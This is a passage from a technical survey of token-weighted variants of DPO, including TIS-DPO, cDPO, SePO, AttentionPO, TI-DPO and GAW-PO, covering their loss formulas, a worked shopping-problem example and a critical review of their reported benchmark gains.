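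DATC needs a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy, and its estimates are reliable only for small changes. Like S2T-RLHF, it also uses positive weights, so every token keeps the sign of the whole response's score or advantage. A correct step in a bad response can be penalized less but never rewarded, and a false statement in a good response still gets some reward. In RTO and PRIME, by contrast, rewards can be positive for some tokens and negative for others in the same response.

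## Weighting tokens in the preference loss

RTO, PRIME and DATC use their token scores in reinforcement learning, so the policy has to keep generating new responses. It takes less compute to assign a weight to each token in the existing preference pairs and leave the rest of DPO unchanged. The weight sets how much the token contributes to the training loss. Methods that do this differ mainly in where they get the weights.

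### DPO with a weight on every token

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so DPO needs only a small change:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \Big[ \sum_t a_{c,t}\, h_{c,t} - \sum_t a_{r,t}\, h_{r,t} \Big] \Big)$$

Here $h_{c,t}$ and $h_{r,t}$ are the log-ratios of token $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses, and $a_{c,t}$ and $a_{r,t}$ are their weights. If every weight is 1, the sums are the log-ratios of the whole responses and the loss is ordinary DPO. The gradient is computed with the weights held constant, so each weight multiplies its token's contribution to the gradient.

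Suppose the three steps of the rejected shopping solution have weights of 0.2 for "Four pens cost 12", 1 for "12 + 5 = 18" and 0.5 for "20 − 18 = 2". With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the first update pushes down the log-probabilities of these steps with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.025. Plain DPO would use 0.05 for all three.

The weights also affect how the log-ratio is split across steps, which the label doesn't determine. In the previous section, plain DPO had the same loss, 0.51, for two ways of splitting the rejected solution's log-ratio of −2.5, one mostly on the mistake and one mostly on the correct first step. With the weights above, the loss is still 0.51 for the first split but rises to 0.57 for the second. The label hasn't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. If the weights of the first two steps were swapped, the wrong split would have the lower loss.

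Weights have two side effects that complicate comparisons between methods. Scaling every weight by the same number is equivalent to scaling $\beta$ by it, so a method with smaller weights may just be training with a different $\beta$. Also, when both responses share an opening, its terms in the loss no longer cancel if its weights differ between the two responses. With weights of 1 in the chosen response and 0.4 in the rejected one, the loss pushes up the probability of the shared text, as it does in DPO-Shift.

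TDPO, short for token-level DPO (2024), does not use token weights, despite its name. It derives its loss from token-by-token decisions but weights all tokens equally. Its change is an extra term that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model at each position. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, build on it and use a term that, with all weights set to 1, is

$$\eta = \beta\,[D(x, y_c) - D(x, y_r)], \qquad D(x,y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

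The loss is then $-\log \sigma(u - \eta)$, where $u$ is the usual DPO quantity. After "12 + 5 =", the log-ratio in $u$ depends only on the probability of 17, while $D$ also changes when probability moves among other tokens, such as 16 and 18.

The extra term seems to matter little. In *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), TDPO averaged 71.7% on GSM8K across three models, and DPO averaged 71.3% from the same starting point. When Liu and colleagues removed the term from their method, the share of safe responses fell only from 96.7% to 95.3%.

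### Probability gaps between two models

TIS-DPO gets its weights from two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which leans toward good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans toward bad ones. A token that $\pi^+$ finds much more likely than $\pi^-$ does is probably a good one. The weight is

$$a_t = \exp\!\big( \pm\, \mathrm{clip}( \ell^+_t - \ell^-_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5 ) \big)$$

Here $\ell^+_t$ and $\ell^-_t$ are the log-probabilities of the token under $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. The sign is plus for the chosen response and minus for the rejected one, and the clip function keeps the difference $\ell^+_t - \ell^-_t$ within the two limits. If a rejected solution contains "12 + 5 = 18" and $\pi^-$ is seven times as likely as $\pi^+$ to write the 18, the difference is about −2. The lower limit raises it to −0.5, which gives the 18 a weight of 1.65. A correct token in the same solution with a difference of 1 gets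 a weight of 0.37. Weights can reach 4.48 in a chosen response but only 1.65 in a rejected one, so the limits allow much more emphasis on the best tokens of chosen responses than on the worst tokens of rejected ones.

The justification starts from an ideal dataset in which every token of a response has the same expected reward, so equal weights would be right. The weights are meant to correct for real data's departure from this ideal. Liu and colleagues support the idea with an upper bound on the chance that the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. For two responses of 100 tokens whose expected averages differ by 0.1, the bound is 37% if each token's reward varies within a range of 1 and 78% if the range is 2. Because the actual chance could be much lower than the bound, this shows only that uneven rewards could make labels noisier, not that they do.

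Liu and colleagues tried three ways to make the contrasting models. First, they gave one model opposite instructions, such as to be harmless or harmful. Second, they fine-tuned two copies, one on the chosen responses and one on the rejected ones. Third, they ran DPO twice, reversing the labels the second time. For training on each of two preference datasets, the table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, rated safe.

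| Source of the weights | Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| Opposite instructions | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| Two fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| DPO in both directions | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

With the last method, helpfulness scores also rose slightly, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to plain DPO's in 79% to 85% of comparisons. The instruction-based weights had little effect, though they helped more when the training responses came from the model itself. Eight of the ten Llama-2 scores for this version are identical to TDPO's, which looks like a copying error.

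Setting all weights to 1 reduced the safe share from 96.7% to 74.9%, close to the result for plain DPO. Random weights reduced it to 21%, but that comparison may be unfair. Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5, the limits on the difference in log-probabilities. If they did this literally, a quarter of the weights were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens.

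They also report that the reward of the chosen responses rose during training on summaries, whereas it fell under plain DPO. They calculated this reward with the token weights, so its rise doesn't prove that the chosen responses became more likely.

The best version of TIS-DPO requires three DPO runs instead of one. The two extra runs train on the same pairs, so they add no information about what raters want. As in RTO, the weights can only amplify what an ordinary DPO run has learned. This amplification seems to help a lot when the goal is to avoid recognizably harmful words.

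### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

cDPO, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, applies the idea of two contrasting models to mathematics. They first looked for the point at which a wrong solution became hopeless. For every token in 200 wrong solutions, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, they sampled 64 completions of the text up to that token. They called a token critical if it was the first one from which no completion succeeded and if fewer than 5% succeeded from any later point. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and the model did much better when it continued with "paid" instead.

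They found a critical token in nearly every solution, but the definition almost guarantees this, since completions fail once a solution has stated a wrong final answer. A more informative result is that about 30% of single attempts succeeded when they banned the critical token and made the model choose another.

The critical token often differed from the mistake that people had marked, in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On MATH, the critical token came before the marked mistake in 56 cases and after it in 31. A correct but unhelpful phrase can lead the model into an approach it can't finish, and a mistake may do no lasting damage until the model builds on it.

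Finding critical tokens this way takes about 581,000 generated tokens per GSM8K solution. cDPO therefore trains a positive model on one correct solution per problem and a negative model on the most common wrong ones. For each token in a rejected response, it computes

$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z_t} \cdot \frac{p^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^2}{p^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad a_{r,t} = 1 - s_t$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the two models' probabilities and $Z_t$ makes the values of $s_t$ sum to 1 over all possible tokens. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. Suppose that after "12 + 5 =", the positive model gives 17 a probability of 0.9 and 18 a probability of 0.1, while the negative model gives each 0.5. Then $s_t$ is 0.01 for 18, which keeps 99% of its penalty.

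A weakness of the formula is that it puts weight on unusual tokens as well as mistaken ones. Where the two models agree, $s_t$ equals the probability they both give the token. If both give "Four" a 10% chance of opening the solution because many other openings are possible, "Four" keeps 90% of its penalty even though nothing is wrong with it.

Lin and colleagues estimate that their method needs 0.002% as much computation as rollouts on GSM8K. This estimate leaves out the 64 solutions per problem that they sample to train the two models. Including them, at 100 tokens per solution, would raise the figure to about 1%, which is still a very large reduction.

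The table gives accuracy averaged over Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeekMath-7B. RPO is DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen response, much like the one Pang and colleagues used.

| Method | GSM8K | 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

cDPO beats RPO by 1.8 and 1.1 points, much less than it beats DPO. During training on GSM8K, it also raised the probability of the chosen solutions while plain DPO lowered it. But cDPO ran at twice the learning rate of the other methods, to make up for its smaller weights. The results also include no run that reduced the penalty on every rejected token by the same amount, so some of the gain may come from weaker penalties in general.

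### A small model that selects the tokens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, give each token a weight of 0 or 1. They had GPT-4 score individual tokens in an instruction-following dataset and found that the highest-scoring 35.6% of the tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the total reward. Their method, SePO, therefore trains on only some of the tokens.

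A small model, the oracle, goes through ordinary DPO first. Its token log-ratios then score every token in the dataset:

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the small model before DPO. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. The large policy then trains on the selected tokens with

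$$-\log \sigma\left( \frac{\gamma}{|S_c|} \sum_{t \in S_c} \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \frac{\gamma}{|S_r|} \sum_{t \in S_r} \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t}) \right)$$

where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the selected tokens and $\gamma$ sets the scale. This loss uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, so it differs from DPO in more than its weights. The closest comparison is SimPO, which also averages over tokens and has no reference model but trains on all of them.

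SePO beat SimPO on all five policy models, which had between 1.1 and 13 billion parameters. The lead was 0.7 to 2.9 points on Arena-Hard and 0.8 to 2.5 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, but all ten favor SePO. On the mathematics and programming questions of a third benchmark, SePO came first in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

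Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the extra tokens neither help nor hurt, although they describe training on all tokens as noisy. For Llama-2-Chat-7B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half of them, then stayed at about 14.7% as they added more. The smallest policy is a partial exception, since including more rejected tokens usually made it worse.

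The oracle can be much smaller than the policy. When an oracle with 410 million parameters selected tokens for a policy with 6.9 billion, the policy's win rate was 13.0%, slightly above plain DPO's 12.8%. With a 70-million-parameter oracle, the win rate was about 7 points lower. Selection also helped on an older dataset with weaker responses, where DPO lowered Llama-2-Chat-13B's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6% and SePO raised it to 13.6%.

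### Attention

Another way to avoid training extra models is to ask the starting model which response is better and record where it looks. In AttentionPO, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, show the model both responses, labeled A and B, and have it answer with one letter. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token feeds into the model's next prediction. The attention from the position of the verdict to a response's tokens becomes their weights:

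$$a_t = |y|\, \frac{A_t}{\sum_q A_q}$$

Here $A_t$ is the attention to token $t$ in the model's last layer, averaged over two passes with the responses in opposite orders, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The weights average 1. Language models give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, so AttentionPO resets that token's weight to the average.

The weights can be very uneven. With one of the two starting models, the most heavily weighted token received 12.4% of a response's attention on average. In a response of typical length (269 tokens), this would be a weight of 33. The tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral". These could well be answers to classification questions, where one word decides which response is better.

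The formula does not depend on whether the model's preference matches the recorded label. If the model prefers the wrong response because of its confident tone, the words that convey that tone may get the largest weights.

The method needs only two extra forward passes per pair, which is much less compute than training another model. Huang and colleagues report gains on AlpacaEval of 12 points for one version of Llama-3-8B and 27 for another. The lead over SimPO, at most 4 points, is a better measure of the weights' effect because SimPO treats all tokens equally.

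Se-DPO (2026) computes token weights from the policy's own current log-ratios, so it needs no other source of weights. When training begins, the policy equals the reference model and all log-ratios are zero, so they can't show which tokens matter. Later, weights that grew with a token's log-ratio could reinforce early mistakes, because a token whose probability had already changed would keep changing. Lafuente-Mercado's small test of similar weights went badly, but it used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well they work in DPO.

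### How strongly a token affects the output

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, or TI-DPO, use gradients to measure a token's importance. They take the score of the model's most likely next token at the end of the response and calculate how sensitive it is to each earlier token's embedding. The weight combines this sensitivity with the token's position:

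$$a_t = \lambda\, \frac{I_t}{\sum_q I_q} + (1 - \lambda)\, P_t$$

where $I_t$ is the size of the gradient and $P_t$ is a bell curve centered on the middle of the response. The curve is there because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts. It gives a token in the middle about seven times the value of one at either end.

This gradient has no direct connection to the preference, since it measures influence on whatever the model would write next. The bell curve weights tokens by position, regardless of their content. In the shopping problem the mistake happens to be in the middle step, but the curve would give a mistake in the first step much less weight. D²PO (2025) instead gives earlier tokens more weight.

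TI-DPO adds a second loss, for which the policy generates a third response. This loss pushes the third response's log-ratios closer to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one.

Across six benchmarks and three models, TI-DPO averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 61.1 for TIS-DPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average over six skill areas fell from 60.7 to 56.6 with equal weights, to 55.2 with random weights, and to 58.3 without the second loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows training.

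Their proofs do little to explain these results. One shows that weights below 1 on unimportant tokens reduce noise in the estimated reward difference, but smaller weights on all tokens would also reduce it. Another shows that the trained policy earns a higher reward, but assumes the weights are close to zero on exactly the tokens that don't matter.

The proof also assumes that the policy stays close to the reference model on tokens with low weights. Huang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a very similar loss. They derive their loss approximately from an objective that applies the same token weights to the penalty for leaving the reference model, so the policy is freer to move away from it on tokens with low weights. In practice, the loss changes the policy little on a token with a low weight, and does little to resist changes there caused by updates meant for other tokens.

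### Whether a penalty would hurt the chosen response

AAO, a method from 2025, was designed to address a problem with DPO, which raises the probability of some content in the chosen response and lowers the probability of the same content in the rejected one. AAO gives lower weights to tokens in one response that closely match tokens in the other. Dutulescu and colleagues object that it compares tokens without their context. If the wrong sum in the shopping problem were 12 instead of 18, AAO would give it a lower weight because the chosen solution contains a 12 elsewhere.

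GAW-PO, their own method, compares gradients, which do depend on context. For a rejected token $t$, let $g_t$ be the gradient of its log-probability. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be a combined gradient for the chosen response in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. Then

$$s_t = \max\big( g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{all}} \big), \qquad a_{r,t} = \sigma\!\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_q |s_q|} \right)$$

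A large positive $s_t$ means that lowering this token's probability would also lower the probability of good responses, so the token gets a small weight. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

This targets the cause of likelihood displacement that Yuan and colleagues identified, which is that $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. The inner product is a sum with one term per rejected token. In the earlier example, the two quantities were 5 and 4, and the chosen response's log-probability changed by −1. Suppose the three steps of the rejected solution contribute 4, −1 and 2 to the inner product. If we ignore $g_{\text{all}}$ and treat each step as one token, GAW-PO gives them weights of 0.27, 0.56 and 0.38. The weighted sum is about 1.3, so the log-probability rises by 2.7 instead. But giving all three steps the same average weight of 0.40 would also raise it, by 2.0.

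The formula never separates tokens very sharply, because $\sigma$ of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A correct step in a rejected response therefore still gets at least 37% of the penalty the worst mistake gets. Tokens that conflict with the chosen response get weights of at most 0.73, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe these weights as close to 1.

Their examples do show that a token's weight depends on context. In one task, the prompt asked for only a data array, and the rejected response put the array in a code block. The marks that opened the block got a high weight there, but a low weight in another response whose prompt had no such instruction.

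Computing a full gradient for every token would take far too long, so GAW-PO computes gradients for only about 160 million parameters. For roughly 209,000 pairs, this took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. A single GAW-PO run therefore takes about 2.6 times as much computation as a DPO run, though later runs on the same pairs can reuse the weights.

### A common test on Olmo 3

Dutulescu and colleagues also compared several of these methods on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with each method on the same 209,000 pairs. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering, with three runs per method.

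| Method | Average score | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | −1.16 |
| DPO | 41.02 | – |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | +0.32 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | −0.11 |
| AAO | 40.52 | −0.50 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | +0.97 |

Judging by the variation between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. TIS-DPO and TI-DPO are therefore hard to distinguish from plain DPO here, even though each did much better than DPO in its developers' tests. TIS-DPO's largest gains in those tests were in safety, which this comparison did not cover.

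Dutulescu and colleagues compared their own method with competing methods, some of which they changed. They ran TI-DPO without its second loss and used fixed values for two thresholds that the original AAO learns. Most importantly, GAW-PO had a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.

GAW-PO's gains over DPO are also uneven. Its scores on the 11 benchmarks add up to 10.7 points more than DPO's, but 7.8 of those points come from just two benchmarks. It gained 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its average gain on the other nine was 0.3 points, and it scored 3.5 points below DPO on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

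### What happens at smaller values of β

In another experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with DPO and GAW-PO at the same high learning rate and varied $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. At the higher values, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison, the two methods performed about equally well. Much of GAW-PO's lead in the main comparison may therefore come from its learning rate.

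DPO performed best with $\beta$ near 0.02, then deteriorated quickly at lower values and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving below 0.02 and reached its highest average, 47.82, at 0.002, better than DPO at any value in the experiment. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by 5.8 points, several times the largest gap between any two methods in the main comparison.

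Dutulescu and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which tokens got the smaller penalties. They compared GAW-PO at this $\beta$ with two simpler schemes. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Benchmarks | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in mathematics (average) | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
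| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| The other six (average) | 54.6 | 52.8 | 51.9 |
| All eleven (average) | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Equal weights, which amount to a strong version of DPO-Shift, prevented most of the collapse. A weaker push against rejected responses was enough to keep DPO stable at a $\beta$ of 0.002. Choosing the tokens carefully added 2.1 points to the average, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+.

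The HumanEval+ result is hard to interpret. Dutulescu and colleagues also tried replacing the dataset's average gradient with separate averages for groups of similar responses. The model scored about 75.6% on HumanEval+ with four or eight groups, but only 63.0% with two. A small change to the gradient-based weights therefore hurt the score almost as much as equal weights did. Training with such a small $\beta$ may sometimes damage programming ability for reasons largely unrelated to how well the weights identify mistakes.

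Mathematics is where the complaint about penalizing correct steps began, yet the gradient-based weights did no better there than equal or random ones.

### Higher scores or fewer labels

The main results for TIS-DPO, cDPO, SePO, AttentionPO, TI-DPO and GAW-PO are higher scores from the same pairs. They don't show that a developer could collect fewer labels and still match plain DPO. SePO's 30% is a share of tokens, and its policy still trains on every labeled pair.

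Token weights could plausibly reduce the number of labels needed. Plain DPO needs many pairs before the penalties on correct steps average out, so reducing those penalties might make each pair more useful. To test this, researchers could train with and without weights on a quarter, half and all of a dataset and compare the learning curves. TI-DPO provides the closest evidence, though it concerns the quality of labels rather than their number. It stayed ahead of DPO when up to 40% of the labels were wrong.

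A fair test would also count the labels used to make the weights. AttentionPO needs none for this, because its judge does not use them, and GAW-PO uses only the pairs it then trains on. TIS-DPO, cDPO and SePO first train other models on labeled responses, and those models could become unreliable with less data.

SePO's experiments show that this can be a serious problem. Llama-2-Chat-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 13.7% when the oracle learned from a random 70% of the pairs, compared with 14.4% when it learned from all of them. When the oracle learned from less than half of the pairs, training on the selected tokens made the policy worse than before training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this happened when the oracle had less than 70% of the pairs, even though the policy still trained on the full set.
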